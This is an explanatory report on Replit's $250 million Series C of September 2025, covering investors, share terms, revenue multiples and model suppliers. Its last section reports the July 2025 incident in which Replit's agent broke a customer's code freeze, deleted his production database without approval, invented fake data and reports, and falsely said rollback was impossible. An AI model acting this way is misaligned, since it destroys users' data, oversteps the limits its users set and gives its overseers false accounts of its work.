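# Replit's $250 million funding round of September 2025

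## What is Replit, and what was agreed in the September 2025 round?

Replit is an American software company whose website lets people write, run and host programs. Amjad Masad, Faris Masad and Haya Odeh founded it in 2016 around a browser-based programming tool. Since September 2024 the business has centered on Replit Agent, a coding agent. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and change software in many steps, with little human direction between them. On 10 September 2025 the company announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion. A valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price new investors pay for their share.

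### From a browser tool to an agent

Replit's name comes from "read-eval-print loop", a programming environment that takes in code, runs it and shows the result at once. Amjad Masad built the first version in Jordan with a classmate, Max Shawabkeh, because he was trying to learn several programming languages a year and had no environment he could move between computers. They released it as open-source code, and Codecademy, a site that teaches programming, used part of it in its first version. This account comes from *Replit* (Bello, Harrison and Chatterjee, 2025), a company profile from Contrary, which holds a stake in Replit. Masad later worked at Codecademy and then at Facebook. He had largely neglected the original site, but it still had about 10,000 users. With a little attention it grew to 100,000 before he left Facebook to start the company with Odeh, his wife, and Faris Masad, his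 brother. Y Combinator, a program that invests in very young companies, rejected them three times, then accepted them into its winter 2018 group after its co-founder Paul Graham noticed Masad's writing about engineering problems. Graham and Y Combinator both invested again in 2025.

Replit first succeeded with students and teachers. That market proved too small, and the company ended its education product in late 2023, according to *How to invest in Replit stock pre-IPO*, a guide from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. By then Replit had an AI tool, Ghostwriter, that completed code and answered questions about it, which helped people who could already program.

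Replit Agent opened the service to people who could not write code. The user types a description of an application, and the agent proposes a plan, including the programming language and the main components, which the user can approve or change. The agent then sets up the environment and builds a first prototype, which takes about ten minutes according to SiliconANGLE's *Replit raises $250M at $3B valuation for its AI application builder* (2025). The user then requests changes over several rounds, and the agent saves versions along the way that the user can return to. The agent can also create a database for the application. When the user presses a button, it packages the finished application and sends it to Google's servers, where the public can use it. People in the industry use the term "vibe coding" for making software by describing it to an AI, without writing or closely reading the code.

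Masad deliberately gave the agent a plain name. In remarks that Bello and colleagues quote, he argued that a human-sounding name would raise expectations, and he wanted users to see something "trying its best to do what you ask, but not necessarily always succeeding." By contrast, the September 2025 announcement described the new Agent 3 as "a true collaborator."

### The price before 2025

Replit had last raised money for itself in April 2023, when it announced $97.4 million at a post-money valuation of $1.16 billion, a figure that includes the new cash (Replit, 2023). The growth fund of Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture firm, led the round. The round also converted earlier investments into shares, including those of more than 2,500 Replit users who had invested through a crowdfunding site the year before. Albergotti (2023), in *There’s a new AI unicorn that will make coders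 faster*, reported that the price was about 50% above the previous one. The service then had 22.5 million users.

Later in 2023, Craft Ventures invested another $20 million. According to the firm's *Why We Invested in Replit*, Replit did not need more capital and used the investment for a tender offer, in which employees could sell some of their shares.

Forge also records each round and estimates Replit's valuation from the charters the company files when it creates new shares. The figures below are from Forge's *Replit stock*.

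| Date | Round | Amount raised | Price per share | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Seed | $5.85 million | up to $1.38 | $20.3 million |
| February 2021 | Series A | $20.8 million | $5.76 | $126 million |
| December 2021 | Series B | $80 million | $32.19 | $800 million |
| April 2023 | Series B-1 and B-2 | $97.4 million | $39.39 and $41.09 | $1.11 billion |
| September 2025 | Series C | $250 million | $91.51 | $3.03 billion |

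The amounts total about $454 million, excluding Craft's $20 million. Forge gives a slightly lower valuation for 2023 than Replit announced.

### Who invested, and why

Replit (2025) named Prysm Capital as the lead investor. The lead normally negotiates the price and main terms for the other investors. Amex Ventures and Google's AI Futures Fund joined as "strategic" investors, meaning companies with a business interest in a start-up beyond the return on its shares. Earlier backers Y Combinator, Craft, Andreessen Horowitz, Coatue and Paul Graham invested again. The press release called the round a Series C, as did a notice from Replit's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), which listed the same lead, investors and purposes.

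Prysm is a growth equity firm, meaning it buys minority stakes in companies that already have customers and want to expand. Jay Park, Muhammad Mian and Matt Roberts, former colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock, started it in 2019. Prysm Capital (2023) reported a first fund of $305 million and more than $1 billion under management. Altss' *Prysm Capital*, a data vendor's 2026 profile, puts the firm's assets at about $6.9 billion and lists the electric-vehicle maker Rivian among its holdings. Replit's $250 million round would have taken up four-fifths of Prysm's first fund, so Prysm probably either drew on other money or supplied well under the full amount. It has not published its share. Park said Prysm invested because of Replit's growth among individuals, teams and large companies.

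Kevin Weber of Amex Ventures, the investment arm of American Express, said the appeal of Replit was that employees who are not programmers could use it to build software. He said he hoped it would speed up product development at companies of every size, but he mentioned no contract between American Express and Replit. Jonathan Silber, who directs Google's fund, said Google wanted business agents that run on Gemini, its family of AI models, and wider use of Gemini among software developers.

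Replit planned to spend the money on "scaling operations, accelerated product development, and global expansion," but did not say how much would go to each. Masad emphasized large companies, where he wanted Replit to become the standard. Teams at Zillow, Duolingo and Coinbase already used it, and the company claimed $150 million in annualized revenue. Annualized revenue is a recent short period's revenue scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve.

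Replit's announcement omitted at least one sizeable investor. Georgian, a growth investor that later led Replit's next round in March 2026, took part through its sixth growth fund, as Wu disclosed in *Why Georgian Invested in Replit* on the firm's site. The omission was not an error, because Replit's incomplete list of backers ended in "and others."

### What $250 million bought

Replit did not say whether the $3 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it was post-money, the investors bought 8.3% of the company. If it was pre-money, the company was worth $3.25 billion after the investment, and they bought 7.7%. Forge lists the Series C as 2,731,845 shares at $91.51 each, or $249.99 million in total, with a post-money valuation of $3.03 billion. Those figures put the stake at about 8.25%, which makes it more likely that the $3 billion was post-money.

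The new valuation was 2.6 times the 2023 valuation of $1.16 billion, though the company described it as "almost 3x". The new share price of $91.51 was only 2.2 times the highest 2023 share price of $41.09, because the number of shares had grown. Dividing Forge's valuations by its share prices gives roughly 27 million shares in 2023 and 33 million in 2025. The Series C accounts for fewer than half of the extra six million, and the rest presumably went mostly to employees, as stock or options.

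The new shares also carry rights that ordinary shares lack. According to Forge, they have a "1.0x non-participating" liquidation preference. If someone buys Replit, each Series C holder can either take back the original investment before ordinary shareholders are paid or convert to ordinary shares and receive a proportional part of the price. If Replit sold for $1.5 billion, half of its 2025 valuation, the Series C investors would receive about $124 million by converting, or their full $250 million by using the preference. Converting would pay more only if the sale price were above roughly $3 billion. Earlier investors have the same kind of protection, with equal rank, and all of these shares carry a 6% dividend that does not accumulate if Replit leaves it unpaid.

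These terms are common in venture deals and mild, since some investors demand two or three times their money back, or their money back plus a share of the proceeds. But they mean the $3 billion valuation probably overstates somewhat what the whole company would have sold for, because it applies the price of protected shares to all shares, including the unprotected ones that employees hold.

Neither Replit nor its investors have published how much each investor paid, who received a board seat, or what decisions the new shareholders can block. They also didn't mention a sale of existing shares like the one in 2023. By Forge's count, newly created Series C shares account for the entire $250 million, which is some evidence that the round included no such sale. Replit could still have arranged one separately without announcing it.

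### Google's several roles

Google invested in this round and was already one of Replit's main suppliers. The two companies had been partners since March 2023, and the applications that Replit's customers publish run on Google Cloud, Google's business of renting out computers and software. Replit has to buy more Google Cloud services as it gains customers.

Google also supplies Replit with AI models, including one from a competitor. According to Google Cloud, Replit chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the code in Replit Agent and ran it through Vertex AI, Google's service for renting access to models. A smaller Gemini model handled features such as a chat assistant. The second version of the agent, in February 2025, also used a Claude model. Google therefore served both companies' models, but its own had the lesser role, and Silber's wish to build agents with Gemini looks like an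 attempt to change that.

Google's AI Futures Fund gives start-ups early access to new models, help from Google's engineers, Google Cloud credits and, in some cases, an equity investment, according to Google's *Helping startups build what’s next with the AI Futures Fund*. ETCentric's *Google Launches AI Futures Fund to Finance, Foster Startups* reports that Replit was among the companies working with the fund before Google formally launched it in May 2025.

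On the day the round was announced, Replit also became available through the Google Cloud Marketplace, an online store where Google's business customers buy other companies' software. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit Brings Vibe Coding to Google Cloud for Enterprises* reports that the two companies made a multi-year agreement in December 2025. Under it, Google Cloud stays Replit's primary cloud provider, Replit offers more of Google's models, and the two sell jointly to large customers. The Decoder's *Google Cloud enters multi-year partnership with Replit* interprets the agreement as partly an effort by Google to compete with Anthropic and with Cursor, another coding tool.

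Some of the money that Google invested may thus return to it as payment for computing and models. Neither company has published the size of the investment or of Replit's bills, so outsiders cannot tell whether this matters much. But it makes Google's participation weaker evidence that $3 billion was a good price, because Google had reasons to want a stake that a purely financial investor like Prysm did not share. Google is also a potential rival, since Forge lists its parent company, Alphabet, among Replit's competitors. In July 2025, Replit had announced a partnership that put its service on Microsoft's equivalent marketplace, so it was not tied to one seller.

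### When the investors settled the terms

The date of the deal matters because in July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a customer's production database, which held a running application's real data. If the investors had committed before then, the price can't reflect how they judged the incident.

Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Leader Replit in Talks for $3 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported the $3 billion figure on 2 April 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, and put the amount to be raised at about $200 million. On the day the round was announced, Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Startup Replit Valued at $3 Billion With New Funding* (2025) treated it as the outcome of those talks. The second article also discloses that Bloomberg's venture arm is an investor in Replit. Between April and September, the amount rose by about $50 million and the valuation stayed the same.

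It is unclear from these sources when the talks led to a signed contract. Georgian wrote in March 2026 that it had begun its checks on the company in spring 2025 and joined the round in the summer. But MEXC's *Georgian Leads $400M Series D Investment in Replit* (2026), a repost of Georgian's press release from the same week, dates the investment to "late last year". In July 2025 Asplund, an analyst at Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, still described Replit as "currently raising" the money in *Replit at $106M ARR*. The month of that note comes from Asplund's later *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY*. Nasdaq Private Market, another marketplace for private shares, gives the most exact date for the Series C, 30 July 2025, on its page *Replit Stock*, but does not indicate whether that was the date of signing, a legal filing or payment.

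The public record does not show whether the investors committed to the deal before or after the deletion. If the deal closed on 30 July, they completed it after the deletion became public and paid the price under discussion since April, but they may have signed binding terms before the deletion. Even an unchanged price would not prove that they disregarded the incident, because Replit's revenue was rising quickly in those months and might otherwise have supported a higher price.

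## Did Replit's revenue support a $3 billion price?

Replit's main argument for the price was its growth. In the September 2025 announcement, Replit put its annualized revenue at $150 million, up from $2.8 million "in less than a year". That is roughly 54-fold growth, and the $3 billion price was 20 times annualized revenue. Replit is private and does not publish accounts, so outsiders can only check these numbers against leaks and estimates. Those broadly confirm the growth, but they also suggest that Replit's actual sales in the year before the deal were well under $75 million and that the cost of AI models used up most of that revenue.

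### How customers pay

Annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue times twelve, predicts the next year's sales best when customers pay a fixed subscription and few of them cancel. Much of Replit's revenue is less steady, because customers pay extra for any use of the agent beyond what their monthly fee includes.

Replit used to charge a flat $0.25 for each checkpoint, or saved version of the application, and lost money whenever a checkpoint cost it more than that. It then switched to effort-based pricing, in which the charge depends on the time and computing a request takes. A simple request can cost as little as $0.06 and a complex one several dollars, according to Sacra's profile of Replit. Customers now cover the extra cost of complex requests, but they may not know in advance how much work a request will take. Later versions of the agent also worked for longer without stopping,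 which raised the cost of a single request.

Jason Lemkin, the software investor whose database Replit's agent deleted in July 2025, reported $607.70 in charges over three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan. If he had spent nothing more that month, Replit would have received $632.70 from him, or $7,592 annualized. A customer who paid only for the plan would add $300 to annualized revenue. But people often build an application in a burst and then stop, in which case Replit would never receive most of the $7,592.

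Lemkin was an extreme case, but usage charges probably mattered across the business. Asplund estimated in July 2025 that Replit had 175,000 paying customers, up from 15,000 a year earlier, and that average yearly spending per customer had risen from about $192 to $575. That is $48 a month, nearly twice the price of the $25 plan, although some customers were on more expensive team plans. About 0.4% of Replit's 40 million users were paying customers.

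### The revenue figures by date

*Replit’s Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents* (Muppidi, The Information, 2025) gives three figures for annualized revenue, the latest from a person close to the company. TechCrunch's *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue* gives one for June 2025, and *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) extends Sacra's estimates to April 2026. The table also includes a $240 million figure that circulated widely from autumn 2025.

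| Date | Annualized revenue | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $2 million | Leak | The Information |
| "Less than a year" before September 2025 | $2.8 million | Company statement | Replit |
| End of 2024 | $16 million | Outside estimate | Asplund |
| February 2025 | over $32 million | Leak | The Information |
| June 2025 | $100 million | Company statement | TechCrunch |
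| June 2025 | $106 million | Outside estimate | Asplund |
| July 2025 | $144 million | Leak | The Information |
| September 2025 | $150 million | Company statement | Replit |
| Autumn 2025 | $240 million | Press accounts, origin unclear | |
| October 2025 | $253 million | Outside estimate | Asplund |
| End of 2025 | $300 million | Outside estimate | Asplund |
| April 2026 | $525 million | Outside estimate | Asplund |

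The three kinds of figure agree fairly well in June and July 2025, when they overlap. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because Sacra may have based its estimates partly on what Replit had already said.

The starting figure of $2.8 million is ambiguous. Replit called it annualized revenue, but tokenfeed's *replit would rather not sell the numbers agree*, a news summary from 2026, calls it annual revenue, and other accounts apply it to the whole of 2024. If it was a full year's sales, Replit compared twelve months of revenue with one month multiplied by twelve, which exaggerates growth. The leaked figures fit either reading. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate between August 2024 and February 2025, annualized revenue passed $2.8 million in September 2024, about a year before the announcement. The same growth rate gives total 2024 sales of roughly $3.7 million, which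 is not far off either. The starting revenue was tiny under both readings, so the difference between them matters little to the price.

The pace of growth in the second half of 2025 is also odd. Annualized revenue apparently rose only 4% between July and September, then more than 60% by October. The $150 million in the announcement may have been a rounded figure from earlier in the summer. The new agent released with the funding, which could work for much longer on one request, may also have pushed up usage charges.

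The $240 million often given as Replit's revenue for 2025 was almost certainly its annualized revenue in the autumn, close to Sacra's estimate of $253 million for October. It can't be revenue for the whole year if the other figures are roughly correct, because a year's sales equal the average of its twelve monthly run rates, and Replit's run rate did not reach $240 million until about October. Drawing straight lines between the dated figures, with $100 million for June and $240 million for October, gives an average of about $134 million. Smoothing out the apparent pause in August and September raises the average to about $141 million.

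The same method gives sales of about $57 million for the twelve months to August 2025, which makes the price more than 50 times revenue instead of 20.

### How the price compared with revenue and with rivals

Investors in a company growing this fast pay for future sales, so a high multiple of past sales does not by itself make the price wrong. The multiple of 20 also depends on the date of the revenue figure. Bloomberg reported talks at $3 billion in early April 2025, when the latest leaked figure, for February, was $32 million. The valuation was more than 90 times that figure, 28 times Sacra's estimate for June, 20 times the company's figure for September and 10 times Sacra's estimate for the end of the year. Investors who agreed to the price in spring took a much larger risk than the announcement suggested, but within months revenue had grown enough to make the price look ordinary.

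It was ordinary by the standards of the industry too. Asplund calculated similar multiples for three rivals:

- Cursor, a code editor used mainly by professional programmers, was worth $9.9 billion on annualized revenue of $500 million in May 2025, a multiple of 20.
- Lovable, which like Replit turns written descriptions into applications, was worth $1.8 billion on $100 million in July 2025, a multiple of 18.
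- Bolt.new, a similar service, was worth $700 million on $40 million in February 2025, also a multiple of about 18.

Replit's price was therefore in line with what other investors were paying. This is only modest evidence that the price was sound, because all four companies sold products built on other companies' AI models. If investors underestimated what those models would cost, they probably made the same mistake each time.

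### How much of the revenue Replit kept

The Information reported that Replit's gross margin ranged from minus 14% to 36% during 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, which for Replit are mostly AI models and hosting. At those margins, Replit spent between $64 and $114 on direct costs for every $100 of revenue. These figures exclude salaries, marketing and product development.

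The interviewer in Sacra's *Finance & ops at Replit on AI-powered development platforms* cited a third figure, between the other two: a gross margin of about 23% for the first half of 2023, compared with 35% for Lovable. The interviewer probably meant 2025, since Replit's agent did not exist in 2023 and Lovable had barely started.

These margins matter more to the price than the exact revenue figure. Asplund puts the typical gross margin for subscription software at about 85%. At that margin, a company with $150 million in annualized revenue would keep about $128 million a year after direct costs, and $3 billion would be about 24 times its gross profit. At a 36% margin, Replit would keep $54 million and the multiple would be 56. At 23%, it would keep less than $35 million and the multiple would be 87. Revenue is also easier to increase when each sale loses money, because customers get computing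 for less than it costs.

Sacra's profile of Replit puts margins on subscriptions at normal software levels and margins on agent use lower, closer to those of cloud computing companies. In Asplund's analysis from autumn 2025, customers who put internal applications into use were more likely to stay than those who only built a lot. They also brought in more of the higher-margin revenue, since a running application needs storage and user accounts. If that pattern holds, Replit's margins should improve as its customers' applications accumulate.

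At a TechCrunch event in San Francisco in spring 2026, Masad said that Replit's gross margin had been positive for over a year, and contrasted this with minus 23% at Cursor, according to tokenfeed. His statement is compatible with the leak only if the negative months came early in 2025, no later than around April. The claim is also weak, because even a 1% margin is positive. Replit has not published the figure, and companies have some freedom in what they count as a direct cost. For example, a company can record the computing used by non-paying users as a marketing expense, which raises its gross margin without saving any money.

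### The companies that supply the models

Replit's margin depends heavily on prices set by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Holmes reported in The Information's *Why Replit is Betting AI Prices Will Never Come Down* that the price of the best models had hardly fallen in a year, while products like Replit and Cursor increasingly relied on models that spend longer on each task. As a result, costs rose even though listed prices did not.

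Anthropic was the agent's most important supplier for much of its history. As late as April 2026, Replit (2026) made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the model behind the agent's "Power" mode. OpenAI became a more important supplier that summer by cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80% on 30 July. On 19 August, Replit introduced a "Free Mode" that runs on Luna. Forlini (2026) explains in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* that customers still need a paid plan, at $20 or $100 a month. Within limits, they can then chat with the agent and give it simple tasks without using up their credit. For harder tasks, the agent switches to a stronger model and returns to Luna afterwards. In OpenAI's *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026), Masad said the price cut had made the offer possible.

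Free Mode partly reverses effort-based pricing, because Replit now covers the cost of simple requests itself. This pays off if Luna stays cheap and the offer persuades more people to subscribe. A week later, the company introduced a system that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost (Replit, *Intelligent Model Routing*, 2026). The system lets Replit move work to the cheapest supplier without asking customers to change anything, which gives it some bargaining power.

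In mid-October 2026 Masad went further and said on stage at the TechCrunch Disrupt technology conference that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic. People close to the company disputed this, according to *Replit adota OpenAI como padrão e abandona Anthropic* (Rockweew, 2026), a Brazilian summary of TechCrunch's report. After the panel, Masad clarified that users could still choose Claude and that OpenAI was now the "preferred" partner because of performance, cost and the strength of the partnership. He also said Replit had until recently been one of Anthropic's five largest customers.

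Replit's product updates support the milder version. Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes* (2026), a copy of those updates, shows that Replit added Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 2 October and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 16 October, within days of the remarks. Pingoru's *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026) records that Replit reported a fault with Anthropic's models in its agent on 2 December. So Anthropic lost its place as the default supplier, but its models remained available. Most users probably keep the default, so Anthropic may still have lost much of Replit's business.

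Replit can therefore make its suppliers compete for its business, but they can also stop supplying it. After the rocket company SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, OpenAI planned to end its agreement to supply Cursor with models on 12 November, according to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their own agents, Codex and Claude Cowork, which Asplund counts among Replit's competitors. They can offer these without paying another company's markup on the model.

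### The next round and the $1 billion target

In a leaked memo to investors, Replit projected $1 billion in revenue by the end of 2027, a target it later brought forward to 2026. The later target appears to refer to annualized revenue, which is easier to reach than $1 billion in sales over a year because it requires only one month with $83 million in revenue. Sacra's estimates imply that revenue grew about 15% a month between the end of 2025 and April 2026, when it reached an annualized $525 million. Replit then needed to grow about 8% a month to reach $1 billion by December. If it did, and revenue rose steadily between those dates, its sales for the whole of 2026 would be about $675 million.

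On 11 March 2026 Replit announced a $400 million Series D at a valuation of $9 billion, three times the September price. Georgian, which had taken part in the September round, led the new one, and Andreessen Horowitz and Coatue invested again. Bacudo's *Replit raises USD $400m, hits USD $9bn AI valuation* (2026) lists Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal among the new backers. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026) also lists the investment arms of Databricks and Okta, two business software companies.

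Replit did not disclose its revenue when it raised money at a $9 billion valuation. Asplund puts that price at about 19 times revenue, but it is 17 times Sacra's revenue estimate for April and 30 times its estimate for December. On either figure, the price rose roughly in proportion to revenue, which doubled between the September announcement and the end of the year and grew by another 75% by April. The new valuation gave the September investors a large gain on paper within six months. This is fairly good evidence that they had not overpaid by the market's standards, although Georgian and several others who invested in the new round were raising the value of shares they already held.

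Prices for Replit's rivals rose too. Lovable was valued at $6.6 billion in December 2025. Sacra estimates its annualized revenue at $250 million at the end of that year and $400 million in February 2026, so the valuation was about 26 times the first figure and 17 times the second, similar to Replit's multiple. Cursor was reportedly discussing a sale to SpaceX at $60 billion in spring 2026, when Masad said he did not want to sell Replit.

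Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin for engineering teams, raised money at a far higher price. *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that it raised $2 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $48 billion, with annualized revenue approaching $900 million. That is about 53 times revenue. Cognition (2026) announced on 25 September that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, and *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by late October it was considering another round at $70 billion to $80 billion. As a multiple of revenue, Replit's March price was a third of Cognition's September price, but the deals were six months apart, and investors may have valued Replit differently by the autumn.

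## Why could Replit's agent delete a customer's production database in July 2025?

Replit's agent could delete the data because it could run commands on the production database without anyone's approval. Each Replit application had a single database, used both for testing changes and for running the published application. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period in which no one may change the software, but the freeze existed only as written instructions to the agent, and Replit's system did not enforce it. Lemkin recovered the data a day later through rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, although the agent had wrongly told him that this was impossible.

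Most of the evidence is Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. But Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out.

### From prototype to rollback

Lemkin runs SaaStr, which organizes events and an online community for founders of business software companies. On 12 July 2025 he wrote that he had built a prototype on Replit in a few hours, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He began a running account on X the next day, which he counted as day 4, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He was building an application for looking up business contacts. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude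 Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. By 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, despite a bill of more than $600.

The customer was complaining about the agent before he discovered the deletion. On day 8 he listed "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data" among the habits he had to work against, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He also had the agent write an apology email, and found half-truths in that too.

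On 18 July, day 9, Lemkin returned to the project and the agent reported that the database appeared empty. When he asked whether it had deleted everything without permission during a freeze, the agent said it had, and that the loss included records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It added that a rollback could not help because it had destroyed every version of the database, and Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again.

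He tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says that Lemkin did so manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Replit did. Both could be loose descriptions of Lemkin using Replit's rollback feature. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) wrongly reported that Replit had no rollback and that Lemkin had lost everything.

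Lemkin went back to work the same day. On 20 July he tried another freeze and complained on X that there was no way to enforce one. Seconds after that post, he wrote, the agent broke the freeze again. He then found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test (an automatic check of one small part of a program) without deleting a database. He concluded that the service was not ready for people without technical training who wanted to make commercial software.

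The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for a project built quickly to try out Replit. Masad used the word too, and it is technically accurate because the database held the live application's data. But none of these accounts describes outside customers losing service, so the practical damage was probably small.

### What made the deletion possible

The main reason was that Replit applications used "a single database for both development and live customer data", as the company acknowledged when it later introduced separate ones, in a blog post excerpted by the news aggregator PulseAugur. In SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin wrote that it had never occurred to his team that the preview and live versions would use the same database.

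Replit used one database for both development and the published application because this simplified changes to the database's structure, which an agent makes constantly as it builds. If the agent added a column for phone numbers, for instance, the published application got it at once. With separate databases, somebody has to carry the change over without damaging the real data. In *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, Thom explains that sharing made changes simpler but put live applications at risk. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a newcomer had asked how to protect live data during updates. The reply recommended separate databases but added that Replit did not directly support them.

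Replit's agent could run destructive commands on the shared database without a person's approval, so an ordinary mistake made while building could immediately affect the real records.

The code freeze could not prevent the deletion because it was only text. Lemkin had typed it into the chat, and the project's standing instructions file, replit.md, contained the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". A language model receives such rules as input, along with the code, the error messages and the rest of the conversation, so they make a forbidden action less likely but do not block it. Software teams usually enforce a freeze in the system that stores or publishes the code, which rejects changes regardless of the author's intent. Lemkin wrote that Replit's architecture had no equivalent, and that other vibe coding services had the same problem.

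He also wrote that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's account links those warnings to the freeze, but The Register quotes the remark from a video, directly after a complaint about invented people, so it is less certain what the warnings were about. The evidence that the agent broke the freeze does not depend on how many warnings he gave, because the agent's own messages quote the rule in replit.md.

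### Which command deleted the data?

According to the agent's output, the command `npm run db:push` caused the deletion. In a project like Lemkin's, this command normally runs Drizzle, a tool that changes the database's structure to match the one described in the code. That can delete data, for example when a table that still holds records has been removed from the code.

But the agent's explanation is inconsistent. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes messages in which the agent wrote that it ran the command after it saw that the database appeared empty, and that Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". Unless one of those statements is false, something else had already removed the records. Either way, the agent's account of the deletion is wrong. Masad's statement confirms that the agent deleted the data, but not which command did it or when.

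The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", a phrase that several news reports repeated. Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days.

### Confessions as evidence

The agent's best-known statements, that it "panicked" and that its error rated 95 out of 100 for severity, are poor evidence of why it acted. A model can often list the commands it ran correctly, because the commands and their results are still in the conversation. It has no comparable record of its reasons, so when a user asks for them, it generates a plausible explanation, and panic is a common explanation in human writing about accidents. Lemkin had also asked for the severity score, so the 95 is a plausible answer to his request rather than a measurement of severity.

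*Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), an Ars Technica article, uses this case to argue that questioning a model about its errors rarely works. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke suggests that Lemkin drew out many of the confessions by pressing the agent until it admitted to making things up. Goedecke also argues that this pressure does harm because a model continues the conversation it is given, so each admission of incompetence makes its next message more likely to resemble the work of an incompetent assistant. Goedecke infers the pressure from the tone of Lemkin's posts. Lemkin's question about the freeze, which already contained the answer, gives the idea some support.

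### Did the agent lie?

Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the agent had deleted the database and then "hid and lied about it". Many news articles combined this accusation with his other complaints. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), for example, describes invented reports and user data as an attempt to hide the deletion.

In The Register's chronology, Lemkin first complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data, fake reports and false statements about a unit test, and only later found the database empty. He mentioned the 4,000 records of fictional people in a video about other errors. These faults were real and arguably a bigger problem for everyday users than a rare deletion. But the chronology suggests that the agent did not invent data to conceal the loss, and nothing published shows that it did. The agent itself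 told Lemkin that the database appeared empty.

Only the agent's false statement about rollback clearly concerned the deletion. It probably wasn't a lie, because the agent probably lacked the correct information. SaaStr's account lists the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback among the causes. The agent should have said it did not know. Instead it claimed certainty and made up a supporting detail, that every version had been destroyed. A customer who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

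Lemkin came to much the same view. On 19 July he wrote that Replit "was wrong", and he later told Fortune that all AIs "lie", with the word in quotation marks. He said that with more experience he "would have challenged that and found out … it was wrong". The charge of lying is harder to dismiss for the unit test, because an agent that runs a test receives the result. Lemkin's posts do not show whether the agent misreported a result or never ran the test.

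The Stack partly blames Lemkin for not reading the manual. Replit had explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback also undoes database changes, and Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, had described the feature when Replit launched it. This is a fair criticism of his first reaction to the loss, though he tried the rollback within a day. It doesn't explain why the agent deleted the database. Reading the manual is also a lot to expect of the customers Replit was trying to attract, since the company advertised "the safest place for vibe coding" to people who could not program and gave them the agent as their main guide.

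### What Replit changed, and how it works now

Masad replied on X on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable" and "should never be possible". NDTV quotes his promise to refund Lemkin and investigate what went wrong. Masad also announced technical changes, and Lemkin answered "Mega improvements - love it!"

Separating the development and production databases removes the main cause. Tessl reports that this change arrived the next day, a Monday, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes it as a beta version. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change only the development database, though it can read live data through a constantly updated copy. A command like the one the agent blamed in July 2025 would now damage only test data.

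The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a customer publishes an update, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to the production database. It first flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a temporary copy, and waits for the customer's approval. But a customer who can't read code may approve a harmful change without understanding it. For example, if someone renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit deletes the data in it.

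Older applications took longer to protect. Lemkin wrote in 2025 that Replit would move them to separate databases automatically, but late in 2026 Replit still warned customers that an application with matching development and production addresses might share one database. Copies of an application could also share the original's database until Replit ended this on 8 June 2026. Replit's ban on changes presumably does not cover databases that customers connect from other companies, because Replit does not manage them.

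Masad promised a one-click restore of the whole project. Rollback had already included the database, so this probably did more to make an existing feature easier to find than to add a new one. A restore limits the damage from a deletion but does not prevent the deletion.

Separating the development and production databases has since made recovery more complicated. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now restores the development database only if the customer chooses to include it, and never restores the production database. To restore production data, customers use a separate function that returns the whole database to a chosen moment within a limited period. This can overwrite newer records, so Replit advises customers to check for that first.

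Replit gave the agent its internal documentation to consult before answering. This addresses the agent's false claim about rollback, though a model can still misread or ignore what it looks up. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a customer describes reminding the agent for months that development and production had separate databases. The agent had been writing data to the development database, where it would never reach the live application, a much less serious error than deleting live records.

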